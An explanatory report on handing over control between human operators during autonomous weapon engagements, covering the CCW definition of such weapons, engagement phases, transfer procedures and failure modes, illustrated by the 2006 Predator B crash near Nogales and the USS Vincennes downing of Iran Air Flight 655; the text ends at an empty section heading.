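# Changing Human Operators During an Autonomous Weapon Engagement

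## Autonomous weapons, engagements and the people who operate them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human carrying out those tasks. Some of these weapons stay active for hours. A person, called the operator, may supervise the weapon during that time and be able to change its instructions or call off an attack. A handover occurs when a second operator relieves the first while the weapon can still strike. A transfer of control from a machine to a person is called a takeover. No public investigation of a handover during an autonomous weapon's engagement has come to light, so most of the evidence on how handovers succeed or fail comes from related work in drone crews, air defence, air traffic control, hospital shifts and driving.

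### What makes a weapon autonomous

States argued for more than a decade over how to describe autonomous weapons. They agreed on a working description on 4 September 2026, when an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, adopted its final report by consensus. Italy's disarmament mission (2026) reports that 128 states backed the agreement. In substance, the description covers any system that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention in those tasks.

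A few hours before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read into the record how the group understood the paragraph. The United Nations transcript of that session comes from speech-recognition software and has no official standing, but the chair's points are clear enough in it. The words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them, so the test is what a system can do, not its intended purpose or main function. The group had considered proposals to use those criteria and did not adopt them. It seems to follow that a munition with two settings, one in which a person approves each strike and one in which nobody does, falls under the description whichever setting the crew has chosen.

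Someone always specifies what an autonomous weapon should look for, so the description also needs to distinguish instructing a weapon from choosing its target. The group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, a draft that the September text replaced, already stated that a human operator setting the parameters of the target did not by itself exclude a system from the description. On the chair's reading of the final text, a system is excluded when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined a "specific group of targets", such as one particular formation. It is still covered when they have named only a category and the system works out which objects belong to it. The description therefore excludes a missile that steers itself into a column of vehicles a scout has just picked out, but covers a munition sent to find air-defence radars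 somewhere in a valley.

Several delegations distrusted the exception. Bangladesh wanted the words reordered to read "a group of specific targets", because a specific group might still let the system choose individual targets within a broader category. The chair kept the original order and relied on the recorded understanding to rule out that reading. Ireland's objection is more relevant to handovers. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland argues that the operator's assessment of the target degrades the longer a system operates and the farther it travels. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but has returned to purely civilian use by the time of the strike. Ireland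 was arguing about which weapons the text should cover, but this degradation affects any long engagement. A change of operator adds to it, since the person who made the assessment may no longer be there to reconsider it.

As the Turkish broadcaster A News explains, the human operator of a remotely piloted drone may make all decisions about targeting and force, whereas a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when or where. Some autonomous weapons do not use artificial intelligence.

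If nobody is controlling a remotely piloted aircraft for thirty seconds while operators change, it keeps flying but does not fire, whereas an autonomous weapon may attack in that time. The experience of drone crews is therefore a good guide to how operators brief one another, but a weaker guide to what happens when the weapon keeps operating during the change.

### One engagement, step by step

An engagement begins when someone activates a weapon against a target or a class of targets, and ends when the weapon strikes, someone stops it, or it expires. Suppose a battalion wants to destroy the mobile air-defence radars in a valley before its helicopters fly through. It has a loitering munition, a small warhead-carrying aircraft that circles while it searches for a target and then dives into it.

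The operator first activates the munition by setting the area and hours in which it may attack and the class of target, then launching it. The engagement is then under way, even though the munition has not yet found a target.

The search that follows is likely to be the longest phase and can last minutes or hours. The munition circles over the valley while its software compares each radar signal or camera image with a stored profile of the target. The operator mostly waits, so this would be the most natural time for a planned change of operator.

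When a signal fits the profile closely enough, the software selects it, perhaps over another candidate nearby. Depending on the design and the setting, the munition then either attacks at once or sends a picture and waits for a person to approve the attack.

The munition then stops circling and begins its approach. If it carries a camera and the link holds, the operator sees the target grow larger on the screen. The last abort point is the latest moment in the approach when a stop command can still prevent the strike. After that, the munition hits regardless of what anyone sees on the screen. A munition that never finds a target eventually reaches the end of its fuel or time window and, depending on its design, lands, destroys itself or falls to the ground.

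Operators need to know what the "stop" command does on the weapon they are controlling. In one design, it ends the engagement. In another, the munition climbs away and resumes its search, so it may select a target again a few minutes later, possibly the same one.

The last abort point depends on how long a command takes to reach the munition and how long the munition then needs to steer clear. Suppose, for illustration, that the command takes 1 second and the manoeuvre takes 3. The last abort point is then 4 seconds before impact, or 240 metres from the target at 60 metres per second. If the video reaches the operator 1 second late, and the operator takes 5 seconds to notice a civilian truck pulling up, decide to abort and press the button, the truck has to appear at least 10 seconds before impact, when the munition is still 600 metres away. An operator who has just taken over will probably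 need more than 5 seconds, so the truck would have to appear earlier by the extra time.

A ship or ground battery defending against incoming missiles goes through the same phases much faster. A missile that first appears on radar at 15 kilometres arrives in 50 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, and in under 17 seconds at 900 metres per second. Detection, selection and firing all have to fit into that time, ideally with some left for a second shot. A person might have time for one decision, most likely a veto, and operators do not change during the engagement.

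Air defence can still involve handovers during an engagement. The crew may switch the system to automatic against the whole class of incoming missiles, starting an engagement that lasts for hours, and the watch changes during that time. The handover then happens during a quiet period, and the danger is that missiles arrive a minute after the new operator takes over.

### How much the human does

People take part in engagements to different degrees. In some arrangements an operator approves every strike, which military writers call having a human "in the loop". SAGE, the American continental air-defence system of the late 1950s, worked this way. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes how SAGE combined reports from many radars, tracked approaching aircraft automatically and showed operators which defences within range could intercept them. The operators, it says, then ordered the engagement.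 Later, SAGE could send updates to the firing units without a person in between. A weapon system can thus come to need less human work over its life without being replaced.

In other arrangements, usually called "on the loop", the weapon proceeds by default while an operator supervises it and can stop it. In practice, this differs most from requiring approval for each strike when the operator does nothing. If the operator is absent, distracted or confused, no strike takes place where approval is required, but a supervised weapon goes ahead. A fumbled handover therefore tends to mean a missed opportunity under approval, whereas under supervision it can remove the only check on the attack. Requiring approval still leaves some risk, because a new operator may approve a target on the assumption that the previous operator had already examined it.

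Other weapons cannot be contacted after launch. People make every decision about them before then, so replacing the operator afterwards does not change the strike. A handover of control matters only if someone can still approve, redirect, delay or stop the strike. Jamming can remove that ability partway through an engagement by cutting contact with a supervised munition, and an operator who takes over at that point can neither monitor nor control it.

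The law can be read in different ways on how much of this involvement it requires of states. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the September report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. Before joining the consensus, Türkiye said that such language should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript. The following week, Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting that states should choose the forms and methods of control for themselves, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Türkiye's and Russia's positions would both allow a state to field a weapon that has an operator for only part of its flight.

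### Operator and commander

The commander decides that an attack should happen, sets its purpose, authorises the area, time window and class of target, and weighs the expected harm to civilians. The operator supervises the weapon within those limits. In a small unit, one person may do both jobs. Replacing that person changes the commander as well as the operator, which is more significant than changing the operator alone.

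More often the commander stays and the operator changes. The authorisation then continues unchanged, since the incoming operator does not reissue it. Suppose the commander in the valley case approved the attack on condition that the munition does not strike a radar beside a clinic. If the software had no field for that condition and the outgoing operator was simply remembering it, the incoming operator may not learn of it, even though the authorisation still stands. The reverse can also happen, when a new commander with different intentions comes on duty while the operator stays the same.

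### What an operator has to know

The standard term for an operator's grasp of events is situational awareness. In a 1995 article, Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studies how people work with complex systems, gave the definition that most of the field uses. Her definition has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future.

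In the valley, an operator at the first level sees that the munition has selected a radar at the northern end, that it has 20 minutes of fuel left and that a white vehicle has stopped beside the target. At the second level, the operator understands that the vehicle is an ambulance with its crew at work, so the strike the commander authorised an hour ago could now kill medical staff. At the third level, the operator realises that the munition will start its dive in about a minute, that the ambulance will still be there, and that the stop command has to be sent before the last abort point.

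Each level depends on the one below, and a person can fail at any of them. An operator who never saw the ambulance, one who took it for a supply van, and one who expected it to drive off in time will all let the strike proceed. Endsley treats awareness as a state of knowledge, separate from the decision that follows. An operator may foresee exactly what will happen and still make a poor decision, or have no working link to carry out a good one.

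### Why operators change in the middle

It is not known how often crews change while an autonomous weapon is in flight. Public accounts from 2026 are still about whether such weapons are in use at all. Human Rights Watch writes of growing reports that armed forces already deploy them. In WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press story, activists say that drones that can strike independently have appeared in select instances but have not been widely rolled out. A News adds that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in a particular attack. None of these accounts describes one operator relieving another. The reasons below therefore come from how the weapons work and from the practices of other crews, especially those of large remotely piloted aircraft. For these aircraft, one crew at the airfield commonly handles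 take-off and landing, while another, far away, flies the mission by satellite.

| Reason for the change | What happens | Can the outgoing operator still explain? |
|---|---|---|
| End of a shift | The engagement outlasts the time one person can stay attentive | Yes, and both know the hour in advance |
| Radio range | The weapon flies out of reach of one control station and another picks it up | Usually, but from a different place and over a voice or text channel |
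| Separate launch and mission crews | One crew gets the weapon into the air and a second runs the search and the attack | Yes, though the launch crew may know little about the target |
| Specialist skill | The situation calls for someone who can, say, interpret an unfamiliar radar signal | Usually, though time may be short |
| Lost link | Jamming or a fault cuts off one station and another still has contact | Perhaps by telephone, from a picture that is already out of date |
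| Injury or illness | The operator collapses, or an attack hits the control post | Often not at all |

Shift changes and the switch from launch crew to mission crew are predictable, so a unit can plan the flight to keep them out of the approach phase. A change made because the operator lacks the necessary skill tends to come just when something on the screen has stopped making sense, so the outgoing operator has to describe something they do not understand. After a lost link, the weapon may have selected a target, or turned towards one, while nobody was watching. The operator who restores contact has to find out what it did before deciding whether to let it continue. An injured operator's replacement has to do the same without anyone to ask.

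## What changes hands when one operator replaces another

A replacement who sits down at an injured operator's console may have working controls within seconds, yet not know what the munition has been doing or whether the commander still wants the attack. Taking control therefore involves several changes, which need not happen together. In a handover, the incoming operator has to receive four things:

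- the technical link, so that the weapon accepts this person's commands and its data reach this person's screen
- the authority to command, which comes from the commander
- the duty to watch, meaning the job of paying attention and acting if something goes wrong
- an understanding of the situation, including how it arose and what will probably happen next

The outgoing operator gives up the link, the authority and the duty to watch, but he keeps his understanding of the engagement. The incoming operator knows only what he told her and what she can see on the screen. Understanding is also the hardest of the four to check. Software can test the link, a duty roster can show who has authority, and the duty to watch usually passes when two people say aloud that it has, but no instrument can show whether the incoming operator has understood.

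Suppose the shift in the valley ends at 18:00. The incoming operator logs in at 17:58, and the munition begins to accept her commands. Under the roster, her authority starts at 18:00, which the log will record as the time of the handover. The outgoing operator stays in his chair until 18:05 to finish his notes, and each assumes the other is watching the picture. At 18:10, on his way out, he remembers to tell her about the radar beside the clinic.

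Military standards are most detailed about the data link. NATO's standard for unmanned aircraft, STANAG 4586, is meant to let one force's control station operate another's aircraft. A draft of its third edition defines "handover" as passing control of an aircraft or its payload from one control system to another, or transferring control of the data link. It uses "aircraft handover" for a transfer from one controlling authority to another. Neither definition mentions the person at the controls. If two operators swap seats at the same console, they have made a handover in the sense used here, but not one between control systems. The draft also leaves out how proficient operators must be and how forces should organise shared control. NATO (2017) has since issued a newer edition, so some details may have changed.

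The standard is still a reasonable guide to the technical side of a handover between stations. Its definition of an unmanned aerial vehicle seems to cover loitering munitions, since it includes expendable aircraft that fly autonomously and carry lethal payloads, though it excludes cruise missiles.

Operators can also hand over control in parts. Under the NATO draft, one station can control the payload, which may be a weapon, while another flies the aircraft, and a third may have permission only to monitor. An operator handing over control therefore needs to specify which functions the other operator is taking over. Splitting control offers less protection with a munition that attacks by diving into its target, because anyone who can steer it can hit something with it.

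### Transfers that resemble a handover

Some researchers use "handover" to mean a machine giving a task back to a person, which is a takeover in this report's terms. In *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2020) propose a car that predicts situations it cannot manage and warns the driver in advance. They outline a simulator study that would compare a beep alone with a beep that has an early request before it, an explanation after it, or both.

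Studies of how quickly drivers take the wheel from an automated car measure a related but different problem. In a takeover, the person starts doing a task that the machine has stopped doing, whereas in a handover during an autonomous weapon's engagement, the machine keeps searching and selecting targets and only its supervisor changes. The driver has also at least been sitting in the car, while an incoming operator may have come straight from a meal. However, the operator can usually question the person she relieves, who may know the reasons for the current settings.

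A takeover and a handover can also happen within the same minute. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built an interface that lets one person supervise up to 15 simulated drones and take manual control of one while the others continue automatically. Drawing on earlier research, they describe such changes of control as among the most demanding events in supervision. One common failure is mode error, in which a system behaves unexpectedly because it is not in the mode its operator thinks it is in. An incoming operator who immediately takes a munition out of automatic search faces that risk without having seen her predecessor choose the mode.

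An operator who passes a target to another weapon still controls the first one. Suppose the munition finds a radar but is short of fuel, so its operator sends the radar's position to an artillery battery. The munition is still circling, and the operator has to keep watching it and may need to stop it from attacking the same radar.

A change of commander is not a handover if the same operator keeps the link, but the operator needs to know about the change before the next decision.

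### A transfer, step by step

The NATO draft's message catalogue includes a request for authorisation from a control station, a response from the module that translates between the station and the aircraft, a message to coordinate the transition of the data link, and a report on the status of the handover. These messages deal with the machines. The people need steps of their own, and a full transfer between two stations might run like this:

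1. Request. The incoming operator, or the commander, asks for control of the munition and states which functions should move. The outgoing operator can object, for instance because the munition has already begun its approach.
2. Identity check. Both people confirm who they are, which stations they are using and which munition they mean. If three munitions are over the valley, a mistake here gives the incoming operator a perfectly good link to the wrong one.
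3. Matching of settings. The incoming operator compares her station with the munition's current state: target class, area, time window, whether a person must approve each strike, and what the munition does if it loses contact. She resolves any difference before control moves.
4. Acceptance. She says that she is ready to take the munition with those instructions. The outgoing operator is still in control and still has the duty to watch.
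5. Confirmation. Control of the link moves. She checks that the munition responds to her station and says that she has control.
6. Release. The outgoing operator acknowledges this and stops sending commands. The commander and any neighbouring units learn who now has the munition.

The release comes last because an outgoing operator who lets go before the confirmation is relying on a link that nobody has tested. This order creates a short period in which both operators might try to send commands, and delay makes the problem worse. In the NATO draft, the interface may guarantee that a message arrives, but not how fast. A command that the outgoing operator sent just before the release could therefore take effect just after it, when the incoming operator thinks the munition is responding only to her commands.

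NATO's design allows a control station to be aboard another aircraft, so the aircraft that launches a weapon could pass it to a controller elsewhere. Suppose a crew launches a munition to search a road in a valley but has to turn away before it gets there. A team on a nearby ridge can see the road better, but the crew may be the only people who know what the munition has already searched. With perhaps a minute of reliable contact, the crew and the team would need to agree on identities and most settings before take-off, leaving only changes, acceptance and confirmation to handle during the flight.

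Autonomy makes the third step harder, because the current settings may not show what the weapon will do later. Under the NATO draft, a station can tell an aircraft to perform an activity immediately or when certain conditions are met, such as after the third waypoint and before the ninth. If circumstances change and the aircraft will now perform an activity it had ruled out, its control module has to report this to the station. Suppose the outgoing operator has stored an instruction to search a second area once the munition passes a certain ridge. If the munition passes the ridge after the handover, it will follow an order that the new operator did not give and may never have seen. Matching the settings therefore has to include pending instructions.

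*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study by the American research organisation CNA, makes a similar point about decisions the machine has already taken. It divides an operation into eleven phases, from search to damage assessment, and allows for a different accountable person in each. One of its questions is whether that person learns of the decisions they have "inherited" from the system in an earlier phase. Otherwise, the person in charge of the final approach might treat the choice of target as settled without knowing that the software made it alone. The study gathers 565 such questions from hundreds of documents on autonomous weapons. It lists possible risks but doesn't show how often they lead to harm.

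### How a transfer can fail

The most obvious fault in a handover is that nobody is in control. Suppose the outgoing operator gives up control of the munition before the incoming station has finished its identity check, and the check fails. If restoring contact takes 40 seconds, a munition flying at 60 metres per second covers 2.4 kilometres in that time. If it is set to attack unless an operator stops it, it could find a radar, dive and strike before either operator is back in contact.

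Supervision can also lapse while both stations show a healthy link. At the 18:00 shift change, neither operator was watching, although the incoming operator could have sent a command at any time. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether a system can move between authorised controllers without leaving any gap in accountability. That is a sensible requirement, but a roster can have no gaps even if nobody looked at the screen for several minutes. Software that detects a broken link may not detect this lapse.

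The opposite fault puts two people in control. For example, the outgoing operator notices an ambulance beside the radar and orders the munition to break off. The incoming operator, who believes she already has control and has not seen the ambulance, sees the munition climb away for no apparent reason. She takes this for a malfunction and sends it back towards the target, cancelling the first order. Both commands were reasonable given what each operator knew.

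A simple remedy is for the weapon to accept commands from only one station at a time. Stumborg and colleagues ask for something close to this, that the system respond only to the people accountable for its use. If the rule were applied strictly, however, the weapon would reject the outgoing operator's abort command one second after he releases control, even though he is the one who saw the ambulance. Alternatively, either operator could stop an attack during the change, but only one could order or redirect it. That seems better for a munition hunting radars on land, where a mistaken stop usually means a missed opportunity, but less clearly so for a ship under missile attack, where a mistaken stop could lead to the loss of the ship.

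Someone may also have control without authority. Suppose the munition drifts out of range of the battalion's station, and an allied unit's station picks it up. The allied operator can now steer it, but the battalion's commander authorised only the battalion's own operator to attack. Shared control makes this more likely, and the higher levels of control in the NATO draft allow for a unit other than the aircraft's own to operate it. Each station is supposed to send only the commands that its current permission level allows. That limits what the allied operator can do, but the software may permit an action that the commander has not authorised, or block one that the commander has. If the two conflict, the allied operator needs to know which applies before doing anything more than keeping the munition clear of people.

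A new operator can also receive authority without control. If the commander puts her in charge while the weapon is still linked to the old station, her abort command has no effect.

Finally, the two stations may have different settings. For example, the outgoing station might require approval for each strike while the incoming station is still set to automatic from its previous mission. If the munition adopts the settings of whichever station controls it, the transfer removes the approval requirement without anyone deciding to. A mismatch between two stations' fuel valve settings caused a large American drone to crash in 2006.

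### The crash near Nogales

The aircraft was a remotely piloted Predator B with a 20-metre wingspan, which US Customs and Border Protection used to patrol the country's southern border. It crashed at about 3:50 a.m. on 25 April 2006, northwest of the airport at Nogales, Arizona, and within 100 yards of a house. Nobody on the ground was hurt. The aircraft had taken off eight hours earlier, according to AeroSafety World (2007), the magazine of the Flight Safety Foundation.

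The ground control station had two nearly identical consoles. According to *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to the border agency, the pilot normally flew the aircraft from one console while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. Both had a lever in the same place. On the console used to fly the aircraft, the forward position opened the fuel valve, the middle position closed it and shut down the engine, and the rear position turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind to reduce drag. On the camera console, the lever controlled the iris, the opening that lets light into the camera. It was usually in the middle position, which locked the iris.

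During the flight, the pilot's console locked up. He could transfer control of the aircraft to the camera console, but the lockup checklist required him to match the levers first by pushing the camera console's lever from the middle to the forward position. He did not consult the checklist or match the levers. After the transfer, the lever's middle position, which had previously locked the camera's iris, shut off the fuel, and the engine stopped.

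The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The main display on the camera console did not normally show engine data, because a camera operator does not need it. A lower display could show the fault, but only among many other warnings, which were not ranked by urgency, and the system sounded the same tone for every fault. He also found it hard to tell whether the second console had locked up. Recorded data later showed that the second console was working, and the NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the problem quickly.

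Without the engine, the aircraft ran on battery power and automatically switched off several systems, including its satellite link and the transponder that told air traffic controllers where it was. The pilot started the procedure that sends the aircraft along a programmed route after it loses contact. The aircraft began to follow the route, but it was gliding and soon sank too low for the ground station's direct radio link to reach it. It left the airspace reserved for it and flew on with nobody in control until it hit the ground. When air traffic controllers called the pilot, he did not tell them that the aircraft had descended out of that airspace.

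The investigators gave two probable causes: the pilot's failure to use the checklist when he changed consoles, and the absence of a flight instructor, whose presence was a condition of his approval to fly the Predator B. They also named repeated, unresolved console lockups, inadequate maintenance by the manufacturer and weak oversight by the border agency. The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) recommends having a backup pilot, or someone who offers equivalent safety, readily available during operations.

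The same pilot moved from one console to another. This was not a handover as defined here, because he kept both authority and the duty to watch. He also needed no briefing, since he had been flying the aircraft himself. The crash is therefore good evidence about matching settings, but almost none about losing knowledge between two people. It shows that changing consoles alone can leave a well-informed operator unable to explain what the aircraft is doing. An incoming operator who had not flown the previous hours would have had even less information.

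### Preventing a mismatch

A checklist is a weak safeguard when an emergency prompts the transfer. A design change proposed after the crash would have blocked any transfer between the two consoles while their levers were in different positions. The NTSB could not judge its effectiveness because the border agency and the manufacturer had not released the details it requested.

Such a block would probably have prevented the engine from stopping. With a weapon, however, a block could shut out the only operator still able to stop the strike. If the first station has frozen or come under attack, the second may have no reliable settings to compare with its own. Alternatively, the weapon could keep its existing settings until the new operator deliberately changes one. The transfer itself would not change any settings, and an abort command could go through before the operators had sorted out every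 difference, but the weapon would also keep any setting that was wrong.

The Nogales investigation found that one pilot entered the altitude for the lost-contact route at the start of a mission, as the rules required, but did not raise it when the aircraft moved to an area that called for a higher value. If contact had failed, the aircraft could have flown below its approved airspace. Comparing the two consoles would not have revealed the problem if the second had copied the outdated altitude. For an autonomous weapon, the equivalent might be a search area that was free of civilians at launch and no longer is. The incoming operator has to check that the settings on both consoles agree and that they still suit the situation.

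### How often transfers cause accidents

The same thing had happened in July 2004 to a Coast Guard Altair, a drone very similar to the Predator B. According to the NTSB, its engine shut down after the crew switched operating positions and the fuel was cut off. That crew restarted it. Two shutdowns within two years suggest a weakness in the design as well as one pilot's lapse, but calculating an accident rate would also require knowing how many transfers went well.

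A larger count would be useful only if it separated the causes. An accident table could list a misplaced lever, a broken link and an operator who never heard about the clinic under the same heading, although each needs a different remedy. Records of damaged aircraft can also miss failed weapon handovers. The link, the authority and the settings may all pass correctly, and the munition may still destroy the wrong vehicle because the new operator did not know what her predecessor knew. In that case no aircraft has malfunctioned, and the munition was designed to be destroyed in use.

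## What the new operator does not know

An incoming operator in the valley can read the munition's position, its remaining fuel and the target it has selected. The display may not show that the outgoing operator has already steered the munition away from that target once. Contextual knowledge is the history, reasons, doubts and intentions behind the current state of an engagement. Some of it may be in a log, but much of it is in the outgoing operator's memory.

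### Four kinds of contextual knowledge

History is what the outgoing operator saw and when. Reasons explain the current plan, including why nothing has happened yet. Doubts are the identifications he questioned or rejected. Intentions include what would make him call the attack off. The table gives an invented example of each from the valley.

| Kind | What the display shows | What the outgoing operator knows | What the incoming operator might do |
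|---|---|---|---|
| History | A radar at the northern end | It arrived 40 minutes ago, and villagers helped to unload it | Assume that only soldiers are nearby |
| Reasons | The munition is circling and has not attacked | The commander is waiting for an ambulance to leave | Take the delay for hesitation and end it |
| Doubts | A close match with the stored target profile | He rejected the same match twice, because it looked like a weather radar | Approve the third match as if it were new |
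| Intentions | Permission to attack until 19:00 | He would stop if the helicopters turned back | Continue an attack that no longer has a purpose |

An operator's doubts are especially hard to recover afterwards. If he studies a target for two minutes and decides to leave it alone, he may send no command, so the command log looks the same as if he had never noticed the target.

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) examined 28 air defence systems and several cases in which such systems shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that people control a weapon meaningfully only if they understand how it chooses targets, understand the situation, and can scrutinise its choices instead of trusting them. A trained replacement already understands how the weapon chooses targets, but she gets much of her understanding of the situation from her predecessor. Without that understanding,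 she is less able to scrutinise the weapon's choices, because it is hard to challenge a target match without knowing what else the match might be.

### The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655

In one well-documented case, people lost this kind of knowledge without any change of operator. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The cruiser's crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

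Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, compared what the crew remembered with tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system. The tapes recorded the aircraft's position and height and many of the operators' button presses. They showed the airliner climbing continuously from take-off until the missiles hit it about seven minutes later, at 13,500 feet.

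The captain, Will Rogers, and his crew stayed at their posts throughout, so the case can't be used to measure how much information a handover loses. It does show how a fact can change as it passes between people, and the memories can be checked against the tapes. Some of the errors may have come more from stress than from communication, because the crew was also in a gunfight on a ship that was turning hard enough to throw books off the desks.

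### Summaries leave out the doubts

A handover briefing has to be shorter than the shift it describes. The outgoing operator will probably keep the conclusion, such as "It's an air-defence radar", because the incoming operator needs it to act. The outgoing operator will probably cut the doubts, such as the reasons it might be a weather radar, because they take much longer to explain and do not change what the incoming operator has to do in the next minute.

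Display designers must also choose how much detail to include. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* (Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan) describes preliminary work in which military personnel tried two displays for assigning missiles to missions. The users generally agreed that the detailed display created too much work, but they felt that the graphical one left out details they needed to understand the problem fully. A new operator listening to a briefing can at least ask for missing details, but only if she suspects that something was left out.

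Aboard the Vincennes, the crew dropped the uncertainty from an aircraft identification in about a minute. The sailor responsible for identifying aircraft saw a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s and announced a "possible F-14". According to Fogarty's chronology, another crew member labelled the aircraft "F-14" on the large display within the same minute, and the captain's air-warfare adviser reported an inbound Iranian F-14 to the task force commander. Some times in the chronology are estimates, so the exact order is uncertain. The label could hold 24 characters, so the word "possible" would have fit. The task force commander had no live data of his own to check the report against, and the identification was one of the three things he considered before agreeing that the ship could fire.

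A minute or so later an officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge it. The ship's next warning on the military distress frequency still addressed the aircraft as an Iranian fighter.

A drawing can also omit a caveat. The large display showed the airliner's route as a single line, although the air corridor was 20 nautical miles wide. Flight 655 was a little over 3 miles from the centre, well inside the corridor. The captain still counted its distance from the line as a sign that it was not an airliner, because the airliners he had seen before kept to the middle. Anyone who took over a console with that display would have seen the line but not how wide the corridor was.

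### Neither operator knows what the other is missing

After four hours of watching the valley, the outgoing operator may find the clinic so obvious that he forgets to mention it. The incoming operator does not know it exists, so she does not ask about it, and both believe the conversation covered everything.

The outgoing and incoming operators may also agree on words that they understand differently. *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (Humr, Canan and Demir, 2024), a conceptual paper, draws on an earlier distinction between knowing that you are in the same situation as someone else and understanding that situation in the same way. Suppose the outgoing operator says, "The northern one is ours." He means that the radar belongs to friendly forces. The incoming operator thinks he means that the battalion has been given that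 radar to attack. Both are looking at the same symbol and would say that they had agreed about it.

Events aboard the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, provide some evidence of this. A data link gave the Sides's captain, David Carlson, much the same picture that Rogers had, and he judged the aircraft not to be a threat. He kept this judgment to himself, so Rogers could not consider it. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history published by the US Navy's historical office, Carlson assumed that the cruiser's more advanced radar gave it a better picture. In an interview for a case study by the U.S. Naval Institute, Carlson recalled thinking of Rogers, "He must know something I don't know."

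The same thing happened inside the frigate. One crew member recognised a routine civilian flight, and another recalled that they had both told the officer directing the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. The accounts also disagree on timing. Fogarty places the recognition about three minutes before the missiles were launched, while the U.S. Naval Institute places it almost at the moment of launch. If the sailors' memory is right, telling the officer was not enough, because nobody checked that the officer had taken it in.

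The inquiry also found a gap in how ships passed on knowledge to one another over several weeks, which is closer to a handover. The task force's ships relied on other ships in the region for everything they knew about civilian transponder codes, the signals that airliners send to identify themselves. The task force's briefing for arriving ships covered civilian flights in general but not particular routes or timetables. The commander first sent out flight information on 28 June, five days before the shooting. Cox writes that a sailor on the Vincennes checked the timetable and reported no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the airport was in another time zone and the flight had left 27 minutes late. The ship had the timetable, but someone with more experience of the airport might have known not to rule out a flight because it was half an hour late.

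An outgoing operator can also pass on only what he knows. In an experiment by Cummings and colleagues, people supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk missiles, with new targets arriving every two or four minutes. Performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, at both arrival rates. This suggests that someone responsible for 16 munitions may start his briefing with gaps in his knowledge that he is unaware of, although the experiment included no handovers and so did not measure how much information is lost in a briefing.

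### When a label starts to mean something else

A ship's combat system gives a radar contact a track number so that people can refer to it. The number is useful only while everyone attaches it to the same object. Suppose the outgoing operator in the valley warns, "Don't trust 12, it may be a weather radar." If the system later renumbers that radar as 15 and gives 12 to a truck, the incoming operator will be careful with the truck and may let the munition attack the weather radar.

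Flight 655 had two track numbers during its seven-minute flight. According to Fogarty, the Vincennes first reported it to other ships as track 4474. Within about a minute, someone aboard had selected it as 4131. The sailor who coordinated tactical information remembered the number changing when the aircraft was still more than 30 nautical miles away. About five minutes after take-off, an operator selected 4474 for five seconds. By then the number belonged to a different aircraft, 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Forty seconds later the number disappeared from the system.

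The inquiry found that track number 4131 had never referred to two aircraft at once during the period, and concluded that the data link had not caused a mix-up between tracks. It gave more weight to stress. A medical team advised that, once the information coordinator believed the aircraft was an F-14, he seemed to have unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief, which the report calls "scenario fulfillment". The report also considered a simpler possibility: if the coordinator read out only the range as the aircraft came closer, people who heard "eleven, ten, nine" could have mistaken a correct range in miles for an altitude in thousands of feet.

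Later writers gave the track numbers a larger role. The U.S. Naval Institute says the number changed because the Vincennes dropped 4474 and adopted the number the Sides had assigned. Cox adds that Rogers asked for an update on 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. The report was accurate, but it described an American jet on its way to land on a carrier. *The Vicennes incident*, written more than five years after the shooting, examines the swapped numbers as "one possible explanation" for the belief that the airliner was descending.

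The inquiry's finding does not rule this out. It concerns whether 4131 referred to two aircraft, whereas the later accounts describe someone who kept using the airliner's old number, 4474, after it had been reassigned to another aircraft. The speeds in the inquiry's chronology fit the later accounts fairly well. Two crew members remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, but the tapes recorded about 380. The aircraft that had taken over 4474 was flying at 448.

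The swapped number is a plausible cause of the false descent, but nobody has established that it was the cause. The released chronology contains no entry for Rogers's question, although parts of it are blacked out. The single reading of 4474 gives a height but does not show whether the aircraft was descending. The inquiry also had another explanation for the 7,800 feet that some of the crew remembered, which was that the airliner was at that height as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

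It is also unclear how much the false descent mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the report and thought it unlikely that the false descent alone had led to the decision to fire, since the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any warning. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data. Fogarty's comment covers the false F-14 code as well as the height, so it does not directly answer Crowe.

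### The first account is hard to give up

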